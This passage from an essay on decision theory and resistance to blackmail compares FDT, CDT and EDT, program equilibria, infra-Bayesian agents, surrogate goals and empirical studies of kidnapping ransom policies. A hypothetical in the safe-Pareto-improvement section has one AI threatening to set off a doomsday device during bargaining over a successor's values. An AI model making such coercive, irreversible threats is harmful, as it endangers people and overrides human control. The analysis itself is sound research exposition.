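Bounded loss also conflicts with denying any reward for hostility. To limit her losses to natural fanatics, the agent must usually give in to them, and adversaries can then gain by manufacturing more fanatics. Deterrence conflicts with honest trade if she cannot tell a threat from an offer, because refusing both drives away her trading partners. In *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, Nesov observes that without this distinction, abstaining from harm looks the same as doing good. For example, someone who doesn't blow up her car would seem to have done her a favor.

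Reliable detection would remove both conflicts, but an adversary can misrepresent how he came by his values. Ensuring that a refused threat leaves whoever is behind it much worse off discourages ordinary blackmailers and builders of proxies without any need for detection, and it doesn't require her to turn away honest partners. It fails against people who would accept any loss to hurt her.

### Death in Damascus

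Death is the extreme case of an adversary with perfect foresight. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death works from an appointment book that he filled in by predicting where everyone would be. Whether the agent stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo, the book already lists the right city.

No policy for choosing between the cities helps. Fleeing fails, and so does tossing an ordinary coin, because Death can work out how it will land. Only a coin that he cannot foresee makes any difference. With survival worth $1,000,000, the journey costing $1,000 and the coin costing $1, the agent's prospects are:

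- Stay: $0.
- Flee: −$1,000.
- Let the coin decide: half of $1,000,000, minus half of $1,000, minus $1, which is $499,499.

With two cities, no decision theory can give her more than a 50% chance of survival. (With ten equally accessible cities and a fair ten-sided die, the limit would be 90%.) Researchers who study algorithms under attack make the same distinction: randomising can help against an adversary who knows the algorithm but not the random numbers, but not against one who knows both. A security guarantee that covers every possible adversary has to cover the second kind too, so in Damascus it can ensure only that she doesn't pay for a camel before she dies.

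CDT does badly here even by this modest standard. A CDT agent who expects to stay in Damascus thinks Death will be there, so she prefers Aleppo, but once she expects to flee, she prefers Damascus. The philosopher James Joyce's version of CDT lets her settle where she is indifferent, with a 50.05% chance of staying. She then has almost an even chance of wasting $1,000 on the journey. She values each city at $499,500 there, and the unforeseeable coin is worth the same to her before its price, so she won't pay a dollar for it.

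Arif Ahmed used the coin as an objection to CDT in 2014, and Schwarz discusses this objection in his post *Dicing with death*. EDT agents buy the coin, as FDT agents do, because both expect Death to be wherever they predictably go. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announces *Cheating Death in Damascus*, therefore counts the case as a success for EDT and criticizes EDT for its handling of XOR blackmail instead.

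### How FDT compares with CDT and EDT

None of the three theories guarantees a minimum outcome, because each maximises an average. Followers of all three would accept a bet with a 99% chance of winning $20,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000, which is worth $9,800 on average. In Mechanical Blackmail, CDT and EDT agents happen to choose the policy with the best worst case, so their worst outcome there is $999,000 better than an FDT agent's.

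CDT and EDT also limit losses to fanatics better than FDT does. An FDT agent has some protection, because she chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss and could always pay every blackmailer $1,000. She therefore never expects to lose more than $1,000 per blackmailer. But this limit is reliable only if her probabilities are right, and she may mistake a fanatic for a predictor and refuse to pay. CDT and EDT agents lose nothing extra by making that mistake, because they pay in either case.

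With honest partners, FDT does at least as well as its rivals in the standard examples. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker rescues only the FDT agent. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who reasons exactly as she does. FDT and EDT agents cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, while CDT agents defect and get $1,000 each. Schwarz thinks FDT's advice is "insane" in this case, as he does in blackmail. These gains depend on knowing who the partner is. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe ten agents who can each pay $1,000 to vote and each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. FDT agents who know that the others follow FDT will vote. If one of the ten is secretly hostile and doesn't vote, the other nine lose $1,000 each.

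FDT's main advantage over CDT and EDT is deterrence. An FDT agent deters a responsive blackmailer if he predicts her accurately enough to satisfy the threshold rule, she is sure enough that he does, and he gains nothing from being refused. Under similar conditions, she also gives nobody a reason to become hostile, provided she can recognise manufactured hostility. CDT and EDT agents pay once the blackmailer's program is running, whatever led him to start it.

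Gradwohl and colleagues' work helps explain why. They look for protocols in which nobody relies on an empty threat, meaning a threat that a player would do better not to carry out when the time came. By their definition, a victim's policy of refusing is an empty threat, since paying is better for her once the letter has arrived. Of the three agents, only the FDT agent would still refuse.

A CDT or EDT agent could get the same deterrence by signing a binding contract never to pay. If a fanatic then threatened her, she would lose $1,000,000, just as the FDT agent would if she refused. The weak floor therefore comes from the policy of refusing, and any agent who adopts that policy takes on the same risk, whatever her decision theory.

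## Formal agents designed to resist exploitation

FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, is not precise enough to support a security proof, because it assumes the agent already has her graph of dependences. Other researchers have defined agents precisely enough to prove theorems about how adversaries fare against them. Each theorem holds only for certain games and adversaries, and most do not cover blackmail.

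### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose two people play a prisoner's dilemma by submitting computer programs, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. The payoffs, taken from Powers and Shoham's example, are 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed that a very short program can make cooperation stable by cooperating if the other program's text is identical to its own and defecting otherwise.

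If both players submit this program, they get 3 each. Anyone who submits a different one faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium.

The same trick works in other games. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold them to, however well they respond. Tennenholtz proves that if the players could reach an outcome by their own choices, including random ones, and it gives everyone at least their threat point, then some program equilibrium produces it. The programs play the agreed outcome if they all match. If one player submits a different program, the others hold that player to their threat point.

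This theorem allows far too many equilibria to guarantee security. In one equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, the first player always cooperates while the second defects 60% of the time, so the first averages 1.2 and the second 3.6. The first player cannot do better by submitting another program, because the second player's program would then always defect and leave her with at most 1.

Successful blackmail can be a program equilibrium too. Suppose the victim chooses whether to pay $1,000 and the blackmailer chooses whether to publish, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. He can make her lose at least $1,000,000 by publishing, and she can prevent him from gaining anything by not paying. Both do better than that if she pays and he stays quiet, so some pair of programs produces this outcome and gives neither of them a reason to switch. The same is true of any ransom up to $1,000,000,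 and of the outcome in which she pays nothing and he doesn't publish. Reading each other's code makes both sides' commitments credible, but the theorem doesn't determine whose commitment prevails.

### Cooperation by proof

Programs that look for exact copies of themselves are also fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the two defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the copy-checker CliqueBot and proposes a more flexible program, FairBot, which searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise.

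"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" calls a program unexploitable if no opponent can defect while it cooperates. FairBot meets this definition almost by construction, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent cooperates. If the axioms prove nothing false, the opponent does cooperate.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other. Mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, which led Demski's agent to avoid a safe bridge, here implies that both cooperate. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

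1. If *A* is provable, the second FairBot cooperates, so *B* is true.
2. If *B* is provable, the first FairBot cooperates, so *A* is true.
3. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, then "*A* and *B*" is true.
4. The axioms of arithmetic are strong enough to prove step 3, so by Löb's theorem they also prove "*A* and *B*".
5. Each FairBot therefore has its proof, and both cooperate.

The argument also holds when the two programs have different text. They can use different programming languages and even, within limits, different axioms.

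FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so misses the extra point it could get by defecting. PrudentBot corrects this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This proof may use one further axiom, that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom, PrudentBot could not prove that FairBot would defect against a pure defector, because an inconsistent system would prove anything, including that the pure defector cooperates.

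The table gives each program's payoff against four opponents.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Exact copy | Copy written differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot looks best here, but it gains its extra point by exploiting a harmless program that ends up with 0, so an agent that can't be exploited may still exploit others. Barasz and colleagues also looked for a sense in which some program of this type is the best possible, but ran into several obstacles.

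A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which extends the result to agents with limited resources. A limited FairBot remains unexploitable because it never cooperates without a proof that its partner will cooperate, but it will defect against an honest partner if that proof is too long for it to find.

A program can avoid proofs by simulating its opponent and copying what it does, but two programs that did only this would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with some small probability and simulating its opponent the rest of the time. If that probability is 1%, the chain of simulations between two such programs stops after about 100 steps on average. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different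 Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), two such programs cooperate in equilibrium even if they use different probabilities. Against a pure defector, the program cooperates 1% of the time and averages 0.99 instead of 1, so it is exploitable in the strict sense, but only by an amount its designer chooses. The advantage is that programs of this kind treat any two opponents that act alike in the same way, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer observe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025).

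*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* also describes a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. This is close to how an FDT agent reasons about a twin. Like FairBot, the program is unexploitable because if it cooperates and its proof is sound, the opponent cooperates too.

### Why these proofs do not cover blackmail

FairBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma this is safe, because a defector always gets at least 1, while a cooperator may get 0. Refusing to be exploited is therefore also the policy with the highest worst-case payoff. FairBot can treat an opponent that hides its code as a defector and risk only a missed chance to cooperate.

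A blackmail victim has no such safe default. If she refuses by default and pays only when she can prove that the blackmailer is a fanatic who ignores her policy, a fanatic whose code she cannot analyse costs her $1,000,000. If she pays by default and refuses only when she can prove that the blackmailer would have left a refuser alone, any ordinary blackmailer can profit by making his code hard to analyse. Even if her proofs are sound, she can be harmed in both cases by what she does when she cannot find one.

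### Choosing against the worst environment

Vanessa Kosoy, who offered in *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?* to defend a position close to FDT, developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel. It is a theory of learning and decision for agents that cannot describe their environment completely.

An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a list of complete descriptions of the world. In an interview with the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained that an agent cannot fully predict someone who is predicting it, since either could then do the opposite of what the other foresaw. If the world contains such a predictor, none of the descriptions on the agent's list is true, and the usual theorems about Bayesian learning no longer apply.

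An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may be incomplete. In Kosoy's example of an endless sequence of zeros and ones, a hypothesis might be that every second digit is zero, with no claim about the others. Mathematically, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit that claim. The agent assumes the worst about whatever the hypothesis leaves open, and chooses the policy with the best average payoff on that assumption. The agent can hold several hypotheses at once and weight them by ordinary probabilities.

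Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent of this kind. In one test, it chooses between two levers. The first pays 1 with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%. An unknown, possibly hostile mechanism resets both probabilities each round. The agent always pulls the second lever, which is sure to average at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first lever had paid better for a long time, since an adversary could be making that lever attractive in order to lower its odds later.

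*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* models a predictor by having the hypothesis leave the prediction open. One can imagine a malicious opponent, "nature", picking whichever prediction will hurt the agent most. But if the agent's act contradicts the prediction, that course of events is impossible and counts as no loss, so nature gains nothing by picking that prediction. In Newcomb's problem, the only prediction that can hurt a one-boxer is that she will take both boxes, which she would falsify. She therefore gets $1 million, while a two-boxer gets $1,000.

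The essay applies the same method to XOR blackmail, with a 1% chance of termites. A policy of paying loses $10,990 on average and a policy of refusing loses $10,000, so the agent refuses. Mechanical Blackmail with a perfect predictor works out similarly:

| Her policy | Nature predicts "pay" | Nature predicts "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter comes, she loses $1,000 | No letter | −$1,000 |
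| Refuse | Contradiction, counts as no loss | No letter | $0 |

So she refuses, as an FDT agent would, and nobody had to give her a graph with logical counterfactuals in it.

### Pseudocausality

The method fails when nothing that happens would contradict a false prediction. Consider the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, who fills box B only if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing box B full. Even if she would leave it, Nature can still predict that she would take both boxes. Box B is then empty, so she never sees it full, and nothing she does contradicts the prediction. Her worst case is therefore an empty box, even though she has exactly the policy that the predictor is supposed to reward.

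Kosoy excludes such problems with a condition called pseudocausality. It serves the same purpose as Yudkowsky and Soares's fairness condition, and in the LessWrong thread Kosoy describes it as weaker than the fairness condition CDT needs and a little stronger than the one FDT is meant to need. Kosoy says that an agent who repeatedly faces a problem that satisfies pseudocausality will converge to the payoff FDT would get. A small error rate is enough to make the transparent problem satisfy the condition, because an occasional full box exposes the false prediction.

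Mechanical Blackmail passes because the dangerous false prediction is that a refuser would pay, and this prediction brings her a letter, which she refuses, contradicting the prediction. The problem arises if her hypothesis leaves open whether the blackmailer predicts anything. A fanatic threatens everybody, so refusing contradicts nothing, and the worst case for a refuser becomes a loss of $1,000,000. An agent who chooses against the worst environment then pays, which deters nobody, just as the maximin policy does not.

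She could instead assign probabilities to the hypotheses "he is a predictor" and "he is a fanatic", but this brings back the threshold rule. Infra-Bayesianism replaces the graph with something more exact, but it does not specify which uncertainties about an adversary she should average over and which she should treat pessimistically. Her answer to blackmail depends on that choice.

### What a learner can guarantee

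Kosoy objects that CDT, EDT and FDT all take the agent's model of the world for granted, when a theory of rational choice should also explain how the agent could have learned it.

Ordinary learning algorithms do badly at this when others respond to the learner's policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), study algorithms that estimate the value of each act and increasingly choose the best. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, every act it takes must look best given that policy. It therefore cannot settle on one-boxing if it keeps exploring and the predictor reads its policy, because for any fixed policy, taking both boxes pays more. (Kosoy says that almost any reasonable learner does come to one-box in a repeated Newcomb's problem. The two claims are compatible, because a predictor who forecasts each act separately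 makes the problem an ordinary one.)

Their main illustration is a self-driving car. Its designers let it choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and find that careful days have fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys. So they deploy careful cars everywhere. Other drivers then learn that these cars always give way, and cut in front of them. The experiment could not have revealed this, because on any given day the other drivers didn't know which style the car was using. Bell and colleagues cite reports that human drivers have bullied timid autonomous cars.

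Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners. They measure regret against the payoff the learner could have been sure of if she had known the true hypothesis. In the lever example, that is 0.4 a round, so a learner who averages 0.4 has no regret by this measure, even if the first lever would have given her 0.7. This standard is less demanding than policy regret, but it lets the adversary choose his behaviour each round based on everything that has happened, provided he stays within the limits of the hypothesis.

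They show that, in two families of problems, total regret can be kept from growing faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds. At that rate, playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round to about a tenth. Their algorithm would take far too long to run, but *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a fast one for a special case in which the learner's options and the possible outcomes each form a ball and everything else is linear.

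A simpler version of their method, with somewhat higher regret, shows how it works. The learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible, picks the option whose worst outcome within the region is best, and plays that option for many rounds. If the average result lies outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. At first the region is too small, which makes the learner too optimistic, but it needs to learn only about the kinds of harm that the adversary actually does. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slight generalisations are NP-hard, so a fast method for solving them would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

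None of these results covers irreversible mistakes. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls such mistakes traps, and says that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of how to handle them. Arora and colleagues' adversary sets a trap by punishing a particular opening move forever. Refusing a blackmailer who turns out to be a fanatic is also a trap if the damage is permanent. The theorems therefore apply to an adversary whom the agent meets many times for small stakes, but not to one who can ruin her in a single encounter.

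One of the experiments by Aryal and colleagues gives some idea of how much reward an agent loses by being pessimistic. One lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also has some chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world and prepares for the worst. Aryal and colleagues compare it with a Bayesian agent that chooses the lever with the highest expected payoff.

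| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian only when the Bayesian's beliefs are wildly wrong. When danger is rare, its caution gives it about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian. An adversary who can corrupt an agent's beliefs makes the case in the third row more likely, so the protection has some value, but it adds a lot of regret for an agent that seldom meets such an adversary. This first implementation's regret also still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it falls short of the guarantees that Appel and Kosoy prove possible.

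### Unfinished work on bargaining

In a repeated two-player game, an infra-Bayesian agent is guaranteed to get about its maximin payoff in the long run. Kosoy calls this guarantee rather disappointing in the LessWrong thread. To achieve it, the agent needs to learn only the rules of the game, and nothing about the other player. Powers and Shoham's tournament showed that an agent can also meet this guarantee while yielding to a bully every time.

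Kosoy then reports a newer line of work, "infra-Bayesian haggling", in which agents converge to outcomes where each player gets more than the maximin payoff and no player could do better without another doing worse. At the time, Kosoy had not written out the full proof, and said that it relied on assumptions about the learning algorithm that were plausible but not yet fully understood.

Even a complete proof would leave considerable room for exploitation. Which efficient outcome the agents reach depends on their initial beliefs. If two people are dividing $10, a split of $9.99 and one cent satisfies both conditions. Kosoy regards this dependence as natural, because how hard an agent should bargain depends on whom it expects to meet. That seems right, but it means that an agent with the wrong expectations can be easily exploited even if the theorem holds.

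### Making carried-out threats less harmful

Some researchers leave open who gives in and try to reduce the damage when nobody does. In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the parties bargain that leave all of them at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were. The Center on Long-Term Risk values such changes because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair.

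One such design gives the agent a surrogate goal, which Tobias Baumann proposed to deflect threats. Suppose a woman hands her affairs to an AI agent and gives it an extra goal she doesn't care about, such as keeping a worthless vase intact. The agent pays ransoms to protect the vase just as readily as to protect her secrets, so a blackmailer can threaten either one.

Suppose the ransom is $1,000, publication would do $1,000,000 in damage, and the agent pays 90% of the time. Carrying out the threat costs the blackmailer $1,000 if he publishes and $900 if he breaks the vase.

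| | He threatens to publish | He threatens the vase |
|---|---|---|
| His average gain | $800 | $810 |
| Her average loss | $100,900 | $900 |

He prefers to threaten the vase, and she loses only the ransoms. Both are better off, and neither had to change how hard they bargain.

The blackmailer still makes a profit, so a surrogate goal does not deter him. It may weaken deterrence slightly. If a refused threat costs him $1,000, an agent that refuses half of all demands leaves him with nothing to gain. If refusal costs him only $900, he makes $50 on average from the same policy, and the agent has to refuse about 53% of demands to stop him. The cheaper it is to break the vase, the weaker the deterrence. The surrogate threat should therefore be only just cheap enough for him to prefer it to the original.

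The arrangement also depends on the adversary making threats for gain. Someone who wants to see the woman ruined doesn't care about her vase, so he will threaten to publish as before, and the vase gives her no protection against him.

Another kind of improvement is renegotiation. The Center imagines two AIs negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. The first demands a 50% share. The second demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. The demands are incompatible, so everyone loses. With renegotiation, each AI submits a program that makes the same demand but adds a clause that applies if talks fail and the other side has a matching clause. Both sides then try to seize control without using any such device, which makes the conflict much less destructive. In another version, the parties simulate a war and abide by the result.

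A party who knows that failure will do less harm may be tempted to ask for more. The obvious remedy is to accept the clause only from a party that makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had rejected it. The Center calls this participation independence. In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues gave conditions under which each party would join such a scheme out of self-interest. In their version, no party does worse than if it had conceded everything the other side asked for. The first AI in the example would therefore do at least as well as it would with a 20% share.

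The Center states that this result assumes the parties commit independently of one another and can check exactly how the other's program would have behaved against a different opponent. It also assumes each party believes that anyone who stays out of the scheme won't bargain harder against those who join. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an adversary who wins a commitment race, conceals his program or deliberately punishes members of the scheme. The Center adds that one of the published algorithms needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

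Oesterheld has also pointed out that showing a surrogate goal is better than some default strategy does not show that it is better than every other alternative. The woman with the vase might do better still with an agent that refuses to pay.

These ideas are meant for AI systems in particular. The Center plans to test whether language models recommend hasty, irreversible commitments that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement later. In its experience, current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even with a lot of explanation.

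### Dividing the gains without rewarding threats

A bargaining rule can encourage threats. Suppose two people are dividing $10 and get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. Before the talks begin, one of them builds a machine that will destroy $4 of the other's property if there is no deal. Using it would cost him $1, so disagreement would now leave him at −$1 and her at −$4. The Nash solution measures gains from those amounts, so it gives him $6.50 and her $3.50, which is $1.50 more for him even though the machine is never used.

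A threat-resistant bargaining solution would still give them $5 each. The ROSE value is one proposal for such a solution. Any such solution has to distinguish a machine somebody built for the negotiation from harm that would have happened anyway, so it needs a baseline, as Nozick's account of coercion did.

It also binds only people who accept it. If the man insists on $6.50 and the woman follows Yudkowsky's rule and considers $5 fair, she accepts just under 77% of the time. He averages about $4.77 after paying when his machine goes off, so he would have done better not to build it. She averages about $1.77, although she could have had $3.50 by giving in.

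## Treating the theory as a rule of thumb

The commenter who called FDT insecure in the LessWrong exchange still considered it a reasonable heuristic. People who call FDT a heuristic don't all mean the same thing.

The commenter seems to mean a rule that does well in most environments and badly in a few, which a hostile person could seek out or create. MacAskill and omnizoid think FDT's advice is useful, if at all, for deciding what kind of agent to become. They accept that being someone who refuses blackmail can be beneficial, but deny that refusing is rational once someone has made the threat. Others see FDT as an approximation to a better theory that nobody has found yet. One participant in the same exchange called it a major advance that was broken in particular ways, and researchers still looking for a logically updateless agent presumably agree that FDT is unfinished.

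Omnizoid disputes whether following a rule is rational when the rule fails. Evidence about real extortionists can show whether the rule usually works, but it cannot answer that question.

### Good dispositions and rational acts

The debate between omnizoid and Heighn ended on this question. Heighn holds that "What type of agent do I want to be?" and "What should I decide here?" are the same question. The reply from omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, offers four cases in which being rational makes someone worse off:

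- A demon pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT.
- Gangs roam about beating up followers of FDT.
- A demon tortures only people who are very rational.
- A predictor who creates only people he expects to cut off their own legs creates a CDT agent by mistake, and she keeps her legs.

The gangs and the demons punish or reward people for how they think, so Heighn can set them aside as unfair problems. They refute the unrestricted claim that rational people always do best, but Yudkowsky and Soares never made it. The lucky CDT agent is a better example because the predictor responds only to what people do. Heighn would answer that this agent is a rare exception, and that most agents with her disposition never come to exist.

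Heighn also gives a positive argument for treating the two questions as one. Nobody can do X without having a decision procedure that does X, and anyone with such a procedure is an X-ing agent. So if it is wise to do X, one should want to be an X-ing agent, and vice versa. The premises are true, but they show only that the act and the disposition always occur together, not that they are equally valuable. A victim who refuses to pay after receiving a letter loses $1,000,000 by refusing. That refusal did not prevent any other letters, but her disposition to refuse may have prevented many. To connect their values, Heighn says that her procedure also makes the decision inside the predictor's head. Omnizoid replies that people make decisions only after they exist. Heighn's argument therefore assumes the view of prediction it was supposed to support.

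A reader of omnizoid's post asked both sides to explain themselves to a foreigner who had never heard the word "rational". Both sides agree that FDT agents get more money in Newcomb's problem, that CDT agents do better once somebody has blackmailed them, and that people blackmail FDT agents less often, so it isn't obvious what they still disagree about. Another reader suggested replacing "rational" with "useful". CDT identifies the most useful act in a given situation, while theories like FDT identify something closer to the most useful algorithm and then follow it. This wording removes much of the dispute, since both sides can accept that the most useful algorithm sometimes picks an act that isn't useful.

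### FDT as a theory of commitment

One proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum is to keep FDT's advice while granting omnizoid's distinction for the sake of argument. It starts from the claim, which hardly anyone disputes, that a person who could bind herself to refuse a blackmailer before he predicted her should do so. She can generalise this by committing now to do, in every later situation, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The proposal calls this the "great commitment", and the study of what it covers "commitment theory". Decision theory can then deal with which choices are rational, and commitment theory with how people should make their future selves act irrationally.

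Suppose a near-perfect predictor demands $100 to keep an embarrassing secret, and he loses a little by making the threat. The victim refuses because she would have committed to refusing before he made his prediction. She can admit that paying would be better for her now and still refuse out of loyalty to her past self. In the thought experiment Bomb, the same loyalty would lead her to take the box with the bomb.

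According to the proposal, these recommendations are the same as FDT's. The main difference is that a follower need not believe that refusing is rational, or that her choice alters what a predictor did yesterday. But she must still work out whose predictions depend on her commitment, so commitment theory does not solve the problem of constructing the FDT agent's graph.

Timing could matter in practice. If a blackmailer finished studying a woman before she made the great commitment, his forecast could reflect it only if he had predicted that she would make it. The proposal dismisses this problem for humans because nobody has been predicting them closely enough for it to matter.

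MacAskill has a similar view, which the proposal calls Global CDT. It applies CDT separately to acts, dispositions and rules, so it can recommend a disposition but reject an act that results from it. The proposal's objection is that people form dispositions in advance, for situations they can foresee, whereas someone who has made the great commitment responds to an unforeseen situation by working out what she should have committed to.

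The proposal calls the commitment tautologically good, since it must be good to commit to whatever it would be good to have committed to. That is true, but it doesn't tell her which commitments those are. That depends on which adversaries she is likely to meet, and she may have to judge this before she knows much about them. Kokotajlo sees this as the danger in becoming updateless. The proposal's author doesn't think the approach ultimately succeeds either, because trying to justify it raises the metaphysical questions it was meant to avoid.

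Thinking of refusal as a commitment also tempts people to add exceptions. A woman might resolve to refuse every demand except one backed by a threat to her life. This exception is sensible if such threats are rare and carry long prison sentences. But it gives a blackmailer who knows about it, and can make either threat, a reason to threaten her life instead of her reputation.

### What an evolutionary contest would favour

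One way to test a rule of thumb is to have it compete directly against alternatives, as Topper (2020) did with FDT and other theories in an evolutionary environment. Topper also reports that FDT performs well on classical game theory problems, and argues for extending it to human problems.

The outcome of an evolutionary contest depends on who else is competing. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Suppose FDT agents always recognise one another and cooperate, and defect against anyone they identify as a CDT agent. CDT agents always defect, but each has a probability *m* of passing as an FDT agent. FDT agents then do better on average than CDT agents when their share of the population exceeds *m*/(2 − 2*m*).

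| How often a CDT agent passes as an FDT agent | Share of FDT agents needed for FDT to spread |
|---|---|
| Never | Any |
| 10% of the time | About 6% |
| 30% of the time | About 21% |
| 50% of the time | 50% |
| Two-thirds of the time or more | FDT never spreads |

FDT agents do well here if they are good at spotting impostors or are already numerous. A small group of them surrounded by skilled impostors would die out.

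Some people think that evolution selects for behaviour like FDT's, and cite revenge. Taking revenge uses up resources and doesn't undo the injury, but a creature known to be vengeful may suffer fewer injuries. The same reasoning should favour people who refuse blackmail, though selection may stop before everyone refuses. Each time the blackmailer with an error rate of 0.09% screens the population, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $900 on average, so refusers gradually become more common. Once they pass his break-even point of about 53% of the population, he stops, and payers are then as safe from him as refusers are.

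Suppose there are also a few fanatics who threaten everybody. Payers lose $1,000 to each fanatic and refusers lose $1,000,000, so payers become more common again while the ordinary blackmailer is inactive. He returns once there are enough payers to make blackmail profitable. The population would hover around the break-even point, with refusers helping to protect payers from him. This assumes that a person meets a fanatic less than about once for every 10,000 times the ordinary blackmailer screens her. If fanatics are more common than that, payers do better even while he is active, and refusers die out.

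### Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

Some real extortionists face policies of refusal, most visibly terrorists who kidnap foreigners. The United States and the United Kingdom say that they make no concessions to such kidnappers, while several European governments reportedly pay. Comparing these governments tests a policy of refusal rather than FDT, because a government expects to deal with kidnappers again, and a CDT agent in its place might also refuse concessions to protect its reputation.

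The strongest evidence for deterrence comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). The study divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and used a statistical model that allows the rate of kidnapping to shift at particular dates. It found that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more from 1978 to 2013. Sandler has described paying as trading roughly one hostage for another. An earlier analysis, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), also found that past concessions had the strongest effect on later kidnappings.

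New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) reached a different conclusion, finding no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. New America, a Washington think tank, compiled public records of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. But jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, compared with only 33% of the Britons and 25% of the Americans.

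The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A count of hostages by nationality doesn't show how many people of each nationality were within reach of kidnappers. If far more Americans than Italians work in dangerous places, 225 American hostages could still mean a lower risk per person. Brandt and colleagues avoid this problem by following changes over time, but a kidnapping group that grows stronger may both win more concessions and take more hostages, without the concessions causing the increase.

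In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018), a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, reviewed these studies and RAND's own case histories from the 1970s. He considers Brandt and colleagues' findings robust but wants a closer look at other circumstances that may have affected them. He also cites a 2015 study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, which found that kidnappers often seize whoever is within reach, so nationality affects what happens to hostages more than it affects who is taken. Jihadists killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. American policy may explain part of this difference, but so may these groups' hatred of a country that was fighting them.

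It is also hard to tell who refused. Concessions of some kind followed 10.7% of the kidnappings of Americans from 2001 to 2013, compared with 23.8% for the countries reputed to pay. Sometimes another government made the concession, or a family or company paid. Uruguay refused to make concessions when guerrillas kidnapped the British ambassador in 1971, and people at the time saw his release as a success for that policy. But in 2002 a newspaper reported that somebody had secretly paid £42,000 for him.

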